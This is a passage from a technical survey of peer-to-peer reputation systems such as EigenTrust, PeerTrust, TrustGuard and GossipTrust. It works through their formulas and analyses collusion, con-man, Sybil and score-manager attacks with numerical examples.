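The tests by Xiong and Liu and by Swamynathan and colleagues included liars who were sometimes honest, but who did not choose their lies to protect their similarity to others. Su, Li and colleagues (2014), a team that included three of the four designers of EigenTrust++, came closer to testing such liars in *Research on Trust Propagation Models in Reputation Management Systems*. They defined a new attack in which spies provide good service and also rate good peers honestly in a certain share of cases, while their accomplices cheat and promote one another.

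The first test compared several methods on an example network with 2 pre-trusted peers, 11 other good peers, 2 spies and 5 accomplices. Using similarity both as a threshold and as a weight worked best, and left the accomplices with hardly any trust. Using it only as a threshold was less effective, because a spy with a similarity of 0.51 passes a threshold of 0.5 and then receives its full share. But the example assumed that spies were less similar to good peers than good peers were to one another, and it set the similarity between good peers and accomplices to zero. It therefore could not show what happens when a spy's ratings match those of honest peers.

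Su and colleagues then tested independent and colluding attackers on a network of 1,000 members of Epinions, a consumer review site. They concluded that limiting trust by similarity resists attack in most cases but not all, and recommended combining the threshold with the weights.

They also recommended a decay factor that reduces the trust passed on in each round. In their formula, this has the same effect on the ranking as raising EigenTrust's restart weight, so the same trade-off applies. For example, a restart weight of 0.2 with a decay factor of 0.5 gives peers the same relative scores as ordinary EigenTrust with a restart weight of 0.6.

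A theoretical study suggests that building up credibility first is not always an attacker's best strategy. Wang, Muller and colleagues (2016), in *Is It Harmful When Advisors Only Pretend to Be Honest?*, measured harm by how little a user learns about the rater's true observations from a series of ratings. They considered a rater that is honest at first and later lies every time. If the user can check each rating afterwards, the first lie exposes the rater, and the user can reverse everything it reports from then on. In this model, the user loses at most one bit of information over the whole series, which is as much as a single yes-or-no rating can convey.

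Attackers do more harm by mixing truth and lies unpredictably. Suppose a quarter of raters are honest, and each rater gives two ratings. Attackers can make both ratings worthless if each tells the truth the first time with a probability of one third. The second time, attackers that told the truth lie, and those that lied choose at random. Half of all first ratings are true, so the user learns nothing from them. Among the raters whose first rating was true, half are honest and half are attackers that lie the second time, so the user learns nothing from their second ratings either.

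This result does not make PSM safe from colluders who lie only about one peer. Wang and colleagues assume a user who draws the best possible conclusions from each rater's history, whereas PSM reduces that history to a single average and never reverses a liar's ratings. Their measure also gives every rating equal importance, but a colluder may need only one successful lie if it persuades a buyer to make an expensive purchase from a cheat.

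## Transaction context and changes in a peer's behaviour

PeerTrust uses context factors partly to stop sellers from building a good reputation on small sales and then cheating on a large one. To handle peers whose behaviour changes over time, Xiong and Liu added an adaptive time window, which quickly lowers a peer's score when its recent record gets worse.

### Honest in small sales, dishonest in large ones

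*Smart Cheaters Do Prosper* (Kerr and Cohen, 2009) simulated the attack in a marketplace with 100 buyers and 750 sellers. A third of the sellers were honest, and a third cheated at random half the time. The remaining third delivered cheap goods, cheated on expensive ones, and kept their honest sales above a minimum share. An honest sale earned the seller 25% of the price, while a fraud earned the whole price. Buyers who shared their experiences always reported them truthfully.

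Under four of the five reputation systems tested, the attackers earned between 126% and 225% of an honest seller's profit. The highest figure came from a system in which buyers ignore others' reports, including warnings, once they have enough experience of a seller. Under the fifth system, Basic Trunits, attackers earned only 35%. Kerr and Cohen attributed this to Basic Trunits changing a seller's trust in proportion to the value of each sale. They did not test EigenTrust or PeerTrust.

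Xiong and Liu proposed a similar remedy, which weights each rating by the size of the transaction, D(u,i), for example its price. The printed formula again leaves out the division. With it, the formula is:

T(u) = Σᵢ S(u,i) × Cr(p(u,i)) × D(u,i) / Σⱼ Cr(p(u,j)) × D(u,j)

Suppose a seller makes 20 honest sales at a price of 10 and then cheats on one sale at 1,000, and all the buyers are equally credible. The seller's plain average is still 20/21 = 0.95, but weighting each sale by its price lowers the average to 200/1,200 = 0.17.

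However, the weighting makes a difference only after the fraud. When the victim looked up the seller, all 20 ratings were 1, so their average was 1 whatever the weights. Xiong and Liu also suggested that a peer could require a higher trust value for a more expensive transaction, but this seller would have passed any threshold below 1.

The lower score protects later buyers for a while. If ratings never expired, the seller would need 1,880 more honest sales at 10 to get back to 0.95. But PeerTrust counts only recent transactions (the last 100 in the experiments), so after 100 more honest sales at 10, the fraud no longer counts and the score returns to 1. At Kerr and Cohen's profit margin, the seller earns 250 from those sales and can then earn 1,000 from the next fraud.

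Weighting by size also makes new attacks possible. A seller with one honest sale at 1,000 and 20 frauds at 10 has a weighted score of 0.83, so it can cheat small customers almost freely. Accomplices can also report expensive sales that never happened. One such sale at 18,800, reported by an accomplice whose credibility matches the other buyers', would raise the first seller's score from 0.17 to 0.95. TrustGuard's transaction proofs would not prevent this, because the seller and the accomplice can sign any price they like.

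A buyer could avoid the original trap by counting only sales of similar value. The seller with 20 cheap sales would then have no score for a sale at 1,000, but neither would an honest seller offering its first expensive item. Before each sale, Basic Trunits requires the seller to set aside an amount of trust that depends on the price, and the market operator blocks the sale if the seller has too little. PeerTrust's weight does not block sales, so the good result for Basic Trunits is only indirect evidence for it. A peer-to-peer network also has no operator to block sales.

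### Trusted for books, not for medical advice

The kind of service matters as well as the price. Xiong and Liu gave the example of someone who might trust a peer to supply books but not medical advice. They gave no formula for this case, and their general formula does not quite fit it, because the transaction context factor, TF(u,i), depends on the peer and its past transaction but not on what the evaluator now wants.

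Suppose a peer has sold 48 books to satisfied customers and given two people bad medical advice. Its unweighted average is 48/50 = 0.96. Someone looking for a book should see a score of 1, and someone looking for medical advice should see 0. Each evaluator therefore needs its own weights for the same ratings.

Xiong and Liu also left open who assigns transactions to categories and how much a good record in one category should count in a related one. Separating the categories also leaves fewer ratings behind each score, and the score for medical advice now rests on two. In PSM, a rater's credibility may not carry over between categories either, since a rater who agrees with the evaluator about booksellers may be a poor judge of doctors.

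The experiments in the 2004 paper leave out both context factors, so they do not show how well either works.

### Rewards for submitting ratings

The community context factor can give peers a reason to rate their partners. Xiong and Liu worried that making people pay for ratings, or submit some before they could see any, might stifle young communities. They proposed a bonus instead:

T(u) = α × (weighted average of u's ratings) + β × F(u)/I(u)

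Here F(u) is the number of ratings u has given and I(u) is the number of its transactions, both in the recent period. With α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, a peer with an average of 0.8 scores 0.82 if it rates every partner and 0.72 if it rates none.

The bonus depends on how many ratings a peer submits, not on their accuracy, so a peer can earn the full bonus by automatically giving every partner a 1. Xiong and Liu do not discuss this problem. These automatic ratings hide cheats from other peers, and PSM discounts them only slightly when cheats are rare.

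The bonus can also rank a worse trader above a better one. A trader who cheats in a quarter of its deals but rates everyone scores 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 = 0.775, while a trader with an average of 0.85 who never submits ratings scores 0.765. A smaller β reduces this distortion but also weakens the incentive to submit ratings. Rewarding only ratings that agree with later buyers' experiences would reduce the reward for empty ratings, but the network would have to judge the ratings themselves.

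In their 2003 paper, Xiong and Liu suggested other uses for the community factor. It could add a peer's older record at a lower weight, or reward peers that upload files instead of only downloading them. The upload bonus has a similar weakness, because its formula counts uploads whether or not the files are authentic.

### The adaptive time window

A lifetime average gives an established peer little reason to stay honest, because one fraud after 1,000 good transactions lowers the average by only 0.001. PeerTrust therefore uses a window of recent transactions, but if the window holds 100 transactions, a peer with a perfect record can still cheat 20 times in a row and keep a score of 0.8.

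To account for changes in a peer's behaviour, Xiong and Liu calculated a second score from a shorter window, which covered 20 transactions in their tests. PeerTrust uses the short-window score if it is lower than the long-window score by more than a set threshold. Otherwise it uses the long-window score. Both calculations use the same credibility weights, so the second adds little computation.

The table shows what happens to a peer that cheats in every transaction after 100 good ones, assuming a threshold of 0.2 and equally credible raters.

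| Frauds in a row | Score from last 100 | Score from last 20 | Score PeerTrust uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

A peer that starts to behave well after 100 bad transactions gets no such jump. After 20 good transactions its short-window score is 1, but PeerTrust uses the long-window score of 0.2. The peer needs 100 good transactions to reach 1.

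Xiong and Liu tested the method in a community with a single malicious peer, whose conduct changed over time. All ratings were honest.

- When the peer built up a reputation and then exploited it, its score eventually collapsed with or without the adaptive window. With only the fixed window, it could cheat for some time at a reasonable score. The adaptive window corrected the score much sooner.
- When the peer tried to repair a bad reputation, both methods required a sustained period of good service.
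- When the peer alternated between good and bad conduct, the fixed window let it gain as much from cheating as it paid to rebuild its score. With the adaptive window, rebuilding cost more than cheating gained. Xiong and Liu tried two speeds of alternation.

A peer can still cheat occasionally without crossing the threshold. If a peer with a perfect record starts to cheat in every fifth transaction, after 20 transactions its short-window score is 0.8 and its long-window score is 0.96. The gap is only 0.16, so the faster correction never starts, and the score falls gradually to 0.8 over the next 80 transactions.

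A peer's score can also recover quickly after a short spell of cheating. After the 20 frauds in the table, 12 good transactions raise the short-window score to 0.6. The long-window score is still 0.8, because these good transactions have so far replaced only older good ones. The gap no longer exceeds 0.2, so PeerTrust returns to the long-window score, and the peer's score jumps from 0.55 to 0.8 in one transaction.

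The shorter window also makes slander easier. Six false ratings of 0 from credible raters would lower an honest peer's score from 1 to 0.70, compared with 0.94 under the fixed window. This problem could not appear in the experiment because no peer in it lied. A higher threshold would protect honest peers better, but it would also let dishonest peers cheat more before the shorter window applies.

Other schemes also separate recent conduct from long-term reputation. In *Reputation Management Systems for Peer-to-Peer Networks*, Qi, Shen and colleagues describe PET, which combines a long-term reputation with a risk measure based on a short recent window. Giving the risk measure more weight helped most when many peers were malicious or uncooperative. EigenTrust, as published, has no time limit on ratings, so a requester with 100 good downloads from a peer can then receive 99 bad ones in a row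 and still have positive local trust in it.

### TrustGuard's penalty for fluctuation

Salehi-Abari and White (2010) describe a "con-man attack" in which a peer repeatedly cooperates until it has regained a high trust value, then misuses it. TrustGuard tries to make each such cycle cost the peer more than it gains. Srivatsa and colleagues divide time into periods and calculate a peer's score in period i as:

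TV[i] = α R[i] + β H[i] + γ (R[i] − H[i])

R[i] is the score that PeerTrust or another method computes from the current period's ratings. H[i] is the average score over a fixed number of earlier periods. The last term responds to change, and its weight γ is small (γ₁) when the peer is doing better than its history and larger (γ₂) when it is doing worse. The formula is based on a controller that engineers use to keep machines steady, which also combines the present state, the accumulated past and the rate of change.

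In one test, Srivatsa and colleagues used α = 0.2, β = 0.8, γ₁ = 0.05, γ₂ = 0.2 and a history of five periods. The table applies these settings to a peer that switches completely from good to bad conduct or back, with its history calculated as a plain average.

| Period after the switch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer starts cheating | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0 |
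| Peer starts behaving well | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 1 |

While cheating, the peer has more trust than its conduct deserves, by a total of 1.80 over the six periods, and while recovering it has less than it deserves, by a total of 2.25. The cycle therefore leaves it with a net loss of 0.45. If both values of γ were 0, each total would be 2.40 and there would be no net loss, so in this example the entire loss comes from treating decline more severely than improvement.

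The tested settings do not follow the paper's own advice to make γ₂ larger than β. With γ₂ = 0.9, the first period of cheating would give 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1, so the score would immediately fall to the bottom of the scale. With the tested value of 0.2, the cheat still scores 0.60 after a whole period of cheating.

Srivatsa and colleagues also tried a more pessimistic average of a peer's past scores, which weights each score by 1 divided by that score, so bad periods count for more. For a peer that scored 1 in four periods and 0.1 in one, the plain average is 0.82 and the pessimistic one is 0.36. In their simulations, the pessimistic average made a high score harder to earn and quicker to lose.

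The TrustGuard paper measured an attacker's cost as the average amount by which its conduct was better than its score. For attackers that switched behaviour every 10 periods, this cost was close to zero without TrustGuard. When TrustGuard used histories of 5, 10 and 15 periods, the costs were in the ratio 0.63 to 1 to 3.02. The longest history also had a higher weight (β = 0.9), so its length may not account for the whole increase.

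An attacker who knows how much history the network keeps can reduce its cost by switching between good and bad behaviour at the same interval, because its last period of bad behaviour is then no longer in the history. Of the four patterns tested, regular switching had the lowest cost to the attacker. Switching at random intervals cost 2.28 times as much, choosing random levels of honesty 2.08 times, and changing gradually 1.36 times.

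A longer history helps, but it takes more storage and calculation. TrustGuard therefore keeps detailed scores for recent periods and increasingly rough averages for older ones. Each average covers twice as many periods as the one before it, so eight numbers summarise about 256 periods. In a test with attackers that switched between good and bad behaviour every 100 periods, a simple history of 10 periods let them recover their trust scores within 10 periods of good conduct. The eight averages preserved much more of the bad record, though it eventually fades from them too.

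A theoretical result by the reputation researcher Chrysanthos Dellarocas suggests that such long histories are unnecessary because ratings from the latest period are enough. Srivatsa and colleagues replied that his result assumes error-free ratings and fully rational peers. When some ratings are wrong, a longer history keeps a few errors from changing the score sharply.

TrustGuard's measure of cost treats all transactions alike. It shows whether an attacker has offset its undeserved trust with good conduct, but not how much money it made. A seller that is honest in sales priced at 10 and cheats in sales priced at 1,000 can have a positive cost and still make a large profit.

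### Attacks that a good record cannot reveal

Xiong and Liu conceded that it is very hard, if not impossible, to prevent every one-time attack by a peer that has always been reliable. Suppose two sellers each have 100 perfect ratings from the same buyers for the same goods, and one plans to cheat in its next sale. Any method that uses only their records must give both the same score. Context weights, shorter windows and penalties for fluctuation therefore cannot distinguish the two sellers before the fraud, though they do change how the network reacts afterward.

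The prospect of a lower score can still deter a seller that wants to stay in business. The strength of this deterrent depends on how the gain from cheating compares with the profit from future sales. At a margin of 25%, a fraudulent sale priced at 1,000 earns as much as 400 honest sales priced at 10. A seller that is about to leave the market has no future sales to lose. Kerr and Cohen call this the exit problem and say it affects most reputation systems.

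A one-time attack can also have many victims. In Kerr and Cohen's simulation, buyers learned whether a seller had cheated them only after 14 days, to allow for processing and shipping. During that time, a seller with a good score can accept any number of orders without delivering anything, and an adaptive window cannot respond because the buyers' ratings have not yet arrived.

Kamvar and colleagues described a related attack on EigenTrust, threat model F. A malicious peer sends a virus in response to every hundredth request and the authentic file otherwise. The malicious peer looks better than an honest one, because honest peers in their simulations sent inauthentic files 5% of the time by mistake. A requester that downloaded 100 files from each would typically have a local trust of 95 − 5 = 90 in the honest peer and 99 − 1 = 98 in the virus spreader. PeerTrust would give them scores of about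 0.95 and 0.99. Its adaptive window would not react, since one bad rating among the last 20 lowers the short-window score by only 0.05.

Kamvar and colleagues acknowledged that EigenTrust does not address this threat. They argued that no reputation system claimed to eliminate all corrupt files efficiently, and that the main problem at the time was the flood of inauthentic files. Most people used these networks to trade music and other media, and relatively few shared programs. This argument is weaker for a network whose members exchange software.

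An average of past ratings estimates how often a peer's transactions go wrong, but not how much harm the failures do. If a virus does 1,000 times as much damage as a broken song, the expected damage per download is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 from the virus spreader and 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 from the honest peer. The virus spreader's expected damage is 200 times as high, even though its score is better.

PeerTrust's context factor could give reports of viruses more weight. With a weight of 100, one report among 100 ratings would lower the score of the peer that spread the virus from 0.99 to 99/199 = 0.50. But victims may not notice the virus until long after they have rated the file as good, and a malicious peer could lower an honest peer's score just as far with one false report.

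## Computing and storing the scores without a central server

In the simplest distributed version of EigenTrust, each peer computes its own score. In every round, it adds up the trust it receives from its raters, then divides its new score among the providers it trusts.

Kamvar and colleagues first present this version, then replace it because a malicious peer could report a high score for itself. The false score would mislead requesters and enter other peers' calculations. Suppose a peer with a true score of 0.001 reports 0.5 and gives all its trust to an accomplice. With a restart weight of 0.2, the accomplice receives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 in the next round instead of 0.0008.

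### Score managers

In the secure version of EigenTrust, a peer's score is computed by other peers, called score managers. Several hash functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, turn the peer's identifier into points in the distributed hash table. Any peer whose region of the table contains one of these points becomes a score manager for that peer. In Kamvar and colleagues' example, three hash functions assign peers 2, 3 and 6 to manage peer 1's score. The paper does not fix the number of managers.

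The calculation has four steps:

1. Each peer submits its normalised local trust values to its score managers.
2. The managers forward each value to the managers of the peer it concerns.
3. In every round, a manager adds up the trust its peer receives and applies the restart. It then sends the managers of each provider that its peer trusts that provider's share of the new score.
4. The manager stops when the score changes by less than a set amount.

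A requester hashes the provider's identifier, asks all the managers for the score and accepts the majority's answer.

A peer's managers see all the values it submits, so they can check that the values add up to 1. The published algorithm omits this check, but without it a peer could create trust by submitting values that add up to more than 1. The managers also need to know whether their peer is pre-trusted, because the restart depends on it. In the simple version, only the pre-trusted peers themselves had to know this.

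A manager that leaves the network hands its data to a neighbour in the hash table. The hash table also keeps copies in case a manager fails. Transferring and copying data takes time in a network whose members come and go. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, simulated a hash table that recorded which peers offered a service. With 200 peers and the heaviest turnover they tried, 11% of results were outdated.

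### How well the protections work

Kamvar and colleagues claim that anonymity, random placement and redundancy protect the scores. Anonymity is meant to stop a manager from favouring an accomplice by hiding whose score it is computing. The manager cannot work backwards from a point in the table to an identifier, but an accomplice can reveal its identifier, and the manager can hash it to check for a match. The accomplice can find its managers because the design lets requesters find them from its identifier. A manager could also hash the identifiers of all the peers it has encountered.

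Kamvar and colleagues expect a well-designed hash table to place peers at random, so that a peer can't take over the region that contains its own score. However, a peer may be able to choose the identifier that the network hashes to determine its position. In their example, the identifier combines a network address with a port number. A computer has about 65,000 ports, and the peer can calculate on its own machine which position each one would give it before it joins.

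Suppose accomplices control 5% of the hash table and every peer has three managers. The probability that a random identifier gives a peer at least two accomplices as managers is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725, so the peer needs to try about 138 identifiers on average. If the accomplices control only 1%, it needs about 3,400 tries, which is still far fewer than the number of available ports.

In 2024 Pierre, Psaras and colleagues demonstrated a related attack on IPFS, a decentralised storage network that uses a hash table to record which peers hold each file. An attacker could make any chosen content unreachable using very few resources. The researchers also developed a defence that detected 99.6% of such attacks.

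How well redundancy protects a peer's score depends on how many of the peer's managers are malicious. Kamvar and colleagues say that a collective could influence the majority vote if it made up more than 40% of the network, but they do not explain that figure. The table shows how often malicious peers would be a majority of a peer's managers if managers were assigned truly at random.

| Malicious peers in the network | 3 managers | 5 managers | 9 managers |
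|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 2.0% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 26.7% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 90.1% |

A malicious collective's control over scores grows gradually with its share of the network, with no sharp limit at 40%. With three managers per peer, a collective making up 20% of peers already controls about a tenth of all scores. Above 50%, adding managers helps the attackers. At 70%, the highest share in the EigenTrust simulations, a collective could set most of the scores directly, regardless of the ratings, but the simulations did not model this.

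The table also assumes that managers fail or cheat independently. Matter and Tran (2025) point out in *Network-level Censorship Attacks in the InterPlanetary File System* that IPFS peers have become concentrated in large public clouds, which exposes them to attacks on internet routing. If several managers of one peer run in the same cloud, a single routing attack could affect them all.

Kamvar and colleagues claim only that the scheme makes successful misreporting unlikely, not that it is secure in the traditional sense. They regard the scoring method as their main contribution and note that it can work with other ways of managing the scores.

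### PeerTrust stores ratings instead of scores

In PeerTrust, the peer that wants a score calculates it from stored ratings, so it does not have to rely on another peer's calculation. After a transaction, each partner rates the other and sends the rating to the peers that store the rated peer's records. A hash table called P-Grid assigns these peers based on the rated peer's identifier. Xiong and Liu chose P-Grid mainly because they had its source code. Each record contains the identifiers of the rater and the rated peer, the rating, a time stamp or counter, and any context such as the price.

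Every peer signs its ratings with a private key, and others can check the signatures with its public key. A peer's identifier is its public key or a hash of it. A peer that stores ratings therefore cannot alter them or invent ratings in another peer's name without detection.

The storing peer also encrypts its reply so that only the requester can read it. Xiong and Liu expected this to stop forwarding peers from selectively discarding replies. But peers can only forward a request if they know which record it is for, so an accomplice could still drop requests for a cheat's record.

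A signature proves who wrote a rating, but not that the rating is true, so accomplices can still sign ratings for sales that never took place.

Signatures also cannot reveal that a rating is missing. Suppose a peer has ten ratings of 1 and ten of 0 from equally credible raters, so its score should be 0.5. If the peer storing these ratings withholds the zeros, the score becomes 1. PeerTrust therefore keeps several copies of the ratings (four in the experiments), calculates a score from each copy and takes the median. If one of the four storing peers withholds the zeros, the median is still 0.5. It rises to 0.75 if two withhold them and to 1 if three do.

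The requester could instead merge the signed ratings from all four copies. One honest storing peer would then be enough to recover the missing zeros, because the others cannot forge ratings to replace them.

The median does have an advantage over EigenTrust's vote when honest score managers report slightly different scores. Suppose three honest managers report 0.101, 0.102 and 0.103 because they stopped calculating at different points, and two malicious ones both report 0.5. A vote that counts identical answers would choose 0.5, while the median is 0.103.

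PeerTrust's identifiers do not solve the placement problem, because anyone can, with little computation, generate key pairs until the hash of one falls in a part of the table that accomplices control.

### What a score costs

The number of messages EigenTrust sends depends on how many peers each member has rated. Suppose 1,000 peers have each rated 20 others and have three score managers each. If every manager sends its values to all three managers of each rated peer, a round takes 1,000 × 20 × 3 × 3 = 180,000 messages, and ten rounds take 1.8 million. This is 1,800 messages per peer, but it produces every score in the network, and a requester can then look up any score with a few queries. Kamvar and colleagues also suggest limiting how many local trust values each peer reports, which worked about as well in preliminary simulations.

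Xiong and Liu criticised EigenTrust as very complex and said it required "strong coordination and synchronization of peers". The second criticism fits the published algorithm, in which each manager waits in every round for all the values it needs, so one manager that stops responding can hold up the others. Managers could instead continue with the last values they received. The scores would still converge as long as updates kept arriving, because the restart shrinks errors in every round.

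PeerTrust needs no common rounds, but a peer that computes TVM from fresh data must retrieve the ratings of all N peers in the network, even to evaluate one, because the trust values depend on one another. Xiong and Liu found that the number of network hops, or steps from one peer to the next, grew in proportion to N.

PSM needs the ratings the provider has received and the past ratings given by each of its raters. In the experiments, a provider had about 100 recent raters, and the evaluator contacted each of them directly. The cached versions of TVM and PSM use stored credibility values, so the evaluator needs only the provider's ratings, which take about log N hops per copy to look up. The table gives the approximate number of hops for one evaluation, assuming four copies and log₂ N hops per lookup.

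| Peers | TVM, fresh | PSM, fresh | TVM or PSM, cached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | at least 1,000 | 140 | 40 |
| 1,000,000 | at least 1,000,000 | 180 | 80 |

PSM requests past ratings directly from the rater, which brings back the problem of self-reporting. A rater that has lied can leave out its false ratings or sign a new set that matches the evaluator's opinions. The evaluator could compare these ratings with the copies in P-Grid, but each comparison would need another lookup.

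At one byte per value, a peer could cache the scores of a million others in about a megabyte. In Xiong and Liu's accuracy tests, cached TVM came reasonably close to fresh TVM, and cached and fresh PSM gave the same results once the system was stable. But peers in these tests did not change their behaviour over time, so old values remained correct.

The loss of accuracy is greater when a peer starts to cheat. If the evaluator has cached a score of 1 for a seller, it does not retrieve the seller's latest ratings, so the adaptive time window cannot lower the score until the cache expires. Similarly, a rater that was honest when the evaluator cached its credibility keeps its full weight after it starts lying. Xiong and Liu suggested refreshing the cache after a certain number of transactions, but did not measure how the interval affects accuracy.

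Cached TVM also gives a default credibility to raters not in the cache. If none of a provider's raters are in the evaluator's cache, the result is a plain average. Cached PSM instead calculates the missing credibility values, so its first evaluations require more computation.

### Computing scores by gossip

Gnutella had no hash table to assign score managers. *Gossip-based Reputation Aggregation for Unstructured Peer-to-Peer Networks* (Zhou and Hwang, 2007) proposed GossipTrust for such networks. In GossipTrust, peers compute global scores by exchanging numbers with random partners.

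In one example, three peers, here called P, Q and R, calculate Q's next score. The ratings from P and R contribute 0.1 each and Q's contributes nothing, so the score should be 0.2. Each peer starts with its contribution and a weight, which is 1 for Q and 0 for the others. In every step, each peer keeps half of each number and sends the other half to a random partner. Its estimate of the score is its current contribution divided by its current weight.

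| Contribution, weight | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.1, 0 |
| After step 1 | 0.1, 0.5 | 0, 0.5 | 0.1, 0 |
| After step 2 | 0.05, 0.25 | 0.1, 0.5 | 0.05, 0.25 |

After two steps, all three peers have an estimate of 0.2. The contributions always add up to 0.2 and the weights to 1, so every peer's estimate approaches the correct total as both spread evenly among the peers. This completes one round of the score calculation, and the next starts from the new scores.

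With the settings Zhou and Hwang recommended for 1,000 peers, GossipTrust needed 15 rounds and 28 gossip steps. If each round takes 28 steps, every peer sends 420 messages, each containing a list of up to 1,000 scores. Zhou, Hwang and Cai (2008) later put the number of messages at roughly n log n for n peers. Traffic grows faster than this count because the lists also get longer as the network grows.

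Zhou and Hwang tested GossipTrust against peers that gave false ratings. A peer can also falsify the numbers it passes on. If R sends a contribution of 0.25 in the first step instead of 0.05, the total rises from 0.2 to 0.4, and all peers eventually agree on 0.4. Signatures do not reveal the change, because each peer is supposed to change the numbers before forwarding them.

In *Reputation Aggregation in Peer-to-Peer Network Using Differential Gossip Algorithm*, Gupta and Singh (2012) had well-connected peers send to more partners in each step, which spreads information faster in networks with a few large hubs. They also gave extra weight to the direct opinions of a peer's neighbours, and calculated that this reduces the effect of colluders elsewhere. By their formula, giving each of 20 neighbours six times the weight of a stranger reduces the error by 9% in a network of 1,000 peers, but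 by only 0.2% in one of 50,000. The calculation assumes that the neighbours do not collude.

### Checking the calculation

A list of EigenTrust scores is easier to check than to compute, because another round of the computation should leave correct scores unchanged. If another round changes the scores by a total of d, their total error is at most d/a, where a is the restart weight. With a = 0.2, a total change of 0.001 means a total error of at most 0.005.

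OpenRank, a project that computes reputation scores for blockchain applications, uses this kind of check in a proof of concept. Fully checking one round takes up to n² multiplications for n peers, or a million for 1,000 peers. OpenRank therefore also offers an "optimistic" mode, in which one computer calculates the scores and publishes a Merkle root, a short code that changes if any entry in the data changes. Anyone can challenge a score. The computer must then reveal the relevant entries, and a program on the blockchain checks them, which takes work that grows only with log n. The method requires a waiting period for challenges and at least one participant willing to look for errors.

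OpenRank's published formula weakens the check by omitting the restart, which would allow only one list of scores to pass. Without the restart, if two groups of peers trust only their own members, any division of trust between the groups can pass, because another round leaves it unchanged.

In *zScore* (2025), a reputation system for blockchain users, validators test whether a random sample of stored scores matches a published Merkle root. As described, this shows that nobody has changed the scores since publication, but not that they were calculated correctly. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026), a protocol for AI agents that has run on a test network, instead publishes signed verdicts with evidence that lets anyone recompute them.

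Cryptographic proofs could remove the need to repeat the calculation. *VerfGraph* (2026) uses short proofs that are quick to check and reveal nothing about the private data behind a result. It applies them to database queries about networks, such as a request for all of one member's neighbours. Such proofs are harder to produce than to check. *Zero-Knowledge Verifiable Graph Query Evaluation via Expansion-Centric Operator Decomposition* (2025) reports that translating graph algorithms directly makes the proof calculation prohibitively large, so it breaks queries into smaller steps. Privacy & Scaling Explorations' *ZK EigenTrust*, a software library for proving EigenTrust scores, has not been maintained since November 2023.

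Zhang and colleagues measured how long it takes to make and check proofs in a prototype that verifies the identity and software of AI agents, but not reputation scores. Making a proof took about 45 to 52 seconds for one kilobyte of data and 180 to 190 seconds for 16 kilobytes, while checking it took about 70 milliseconds for either size.

Zhang and colleagues also proposed MG-EigenTrust, which calculates separate scores for each topic, mainly to stop agents from building a reputation in one topic and exploiting it in another. Only agents active in several topics pass summaries between topics, and in a simulation this reduced the number of reputation entries exchanged per update from 285 to 45. Zhang and colleagues did not measure network traffic. They list higher implementation and governance costs as the method's main limitation.

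## Choosing a peer and admitting newcomers

The rule a requester uses to choose among the scored peers that offer a file affects how evenly peers share the work and whether a peer without a record can ever build one.

### Picking a provider

Kamvar and colleagues compared two rules for choosing a peer to download from. Under the deterministic rule, the requester chooses the responding peer with the highest global trust. Under the probabilistic rule, it chooses a responding peer at random, with probability proportional to that peer's global trust. If three peers with scores of 0.010, 0.005 and 0.001 offer a file, the requester always chooses the first under the deterministic rule, but chooses them 62.5%, 31.25% and 6.25% of the time under the probabilistic rule.

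The EigenTrust paper tested how the rules spread the load in a network of 20 good peers, with no malicious or pre-trusted ones. An even split would have given each peer 5% of the uploads. Under the deterministic rule, one peer uploaded far more than the others and was on course to supply virtually every request it could answer, because each good download raised its score and brought it the next request. A different peer dominated in each run. Its service was no better than the others', since all the peers made mistakes at the same rate.

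With the probabilistic rule, the busiest peer supplied about 8% of downloads, and the load was spread much as it would be if peers were chosen at random. Both rules prevented inauthentic downloads equally well, so Kamvar and colleagues used the probabilistic rule in their other experiments. The probabilistic rule still sends more requests to peers with a head start, and the load test lasted only 20 query cycles, which may be too short to show the full effect.

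A requester can also take its own experience into account by giving each provider this weight:

d × global trust + (1 − d) × the requester's normalised local trust in the provider

Here d is a number between 0 and 1. In the earlier three-peer network, B had received more bad files than good ones from C. Using global trust alone, B would still choose C over A 14% of the time. With d = 0.5, this falls to 5%, because B's good record with A also counts. But C's bad files do not lower its weight below that of a stranger with the same global trust, since normalisation sets both local trust values to zero.

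A peer using PeerTrust can either deal only with peers whose trust value meets a threshold or choose the peer with the highest trust value. Xiong and Liu suggest that the threshold should depend on how willing the peer is to trust others and on the value of the transaction. For file sharing, they suggest first narrowing the list of providers by criteria such as connection speed, then choosing the one with the highest trust value.

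Xiong and Liu tested only the highest-score rule and did not measure load. The rule would probably concentrate downloads less than it does in EigenTrust, because PeerTrust's scores are averages and further transactions cannot raise a perfect score. But it can favour peers with very short records. A peer with a single perfect rating scores 1 and beats a peer with 99 good ratings out of 100. A threshold of 0.9 would accept both, and the requester could then spread its downloads between them. But a requester using a threshold may find that no peer qualifies.

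### A reserve for unknown peers

A newcomer has no ratings, so its EigenTrust score is 0, the same as that of a known cheat. If peers chose whom to download from strictly in proportion to these scores, nobody would choose the newcomer, and it could never earn a score. EigenTrust therefore reserves 10% of choices for responding peers with a score of zero. Kamvar and colleagues chose this figure from experience, to balance giving newcomers a chance against the risk of exposing requesters to cheats.

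The reserve for unknown peers can make a newcomer less likely to be chosen after its first success. A newcomer that is the only unknown peer to answer a request has a 10% chance of selection. If it then earns a score of 0.001 and competes with peers whose scores add up to 0.099, its chance falls to 1%.

Threat model E in the EigenTrust paper is a Sybil attack on the share of downloads reserved for peers with no reputation. One attacker brings thousands of identities into the network. Whenever a requester picks one of them, that identity sends an inauthentic file, disconnects and returns under a new name. The attacker has no reputation to lose, and its identities can take over nearly all of the reserved downloads.

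Kamvar and colleagues did not simulate this attack, but a short calculation gives its approximate effect. If fake identities fill the reserve and other providers send bad files 5% of the time, the share of inauthentic downloads is:

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145

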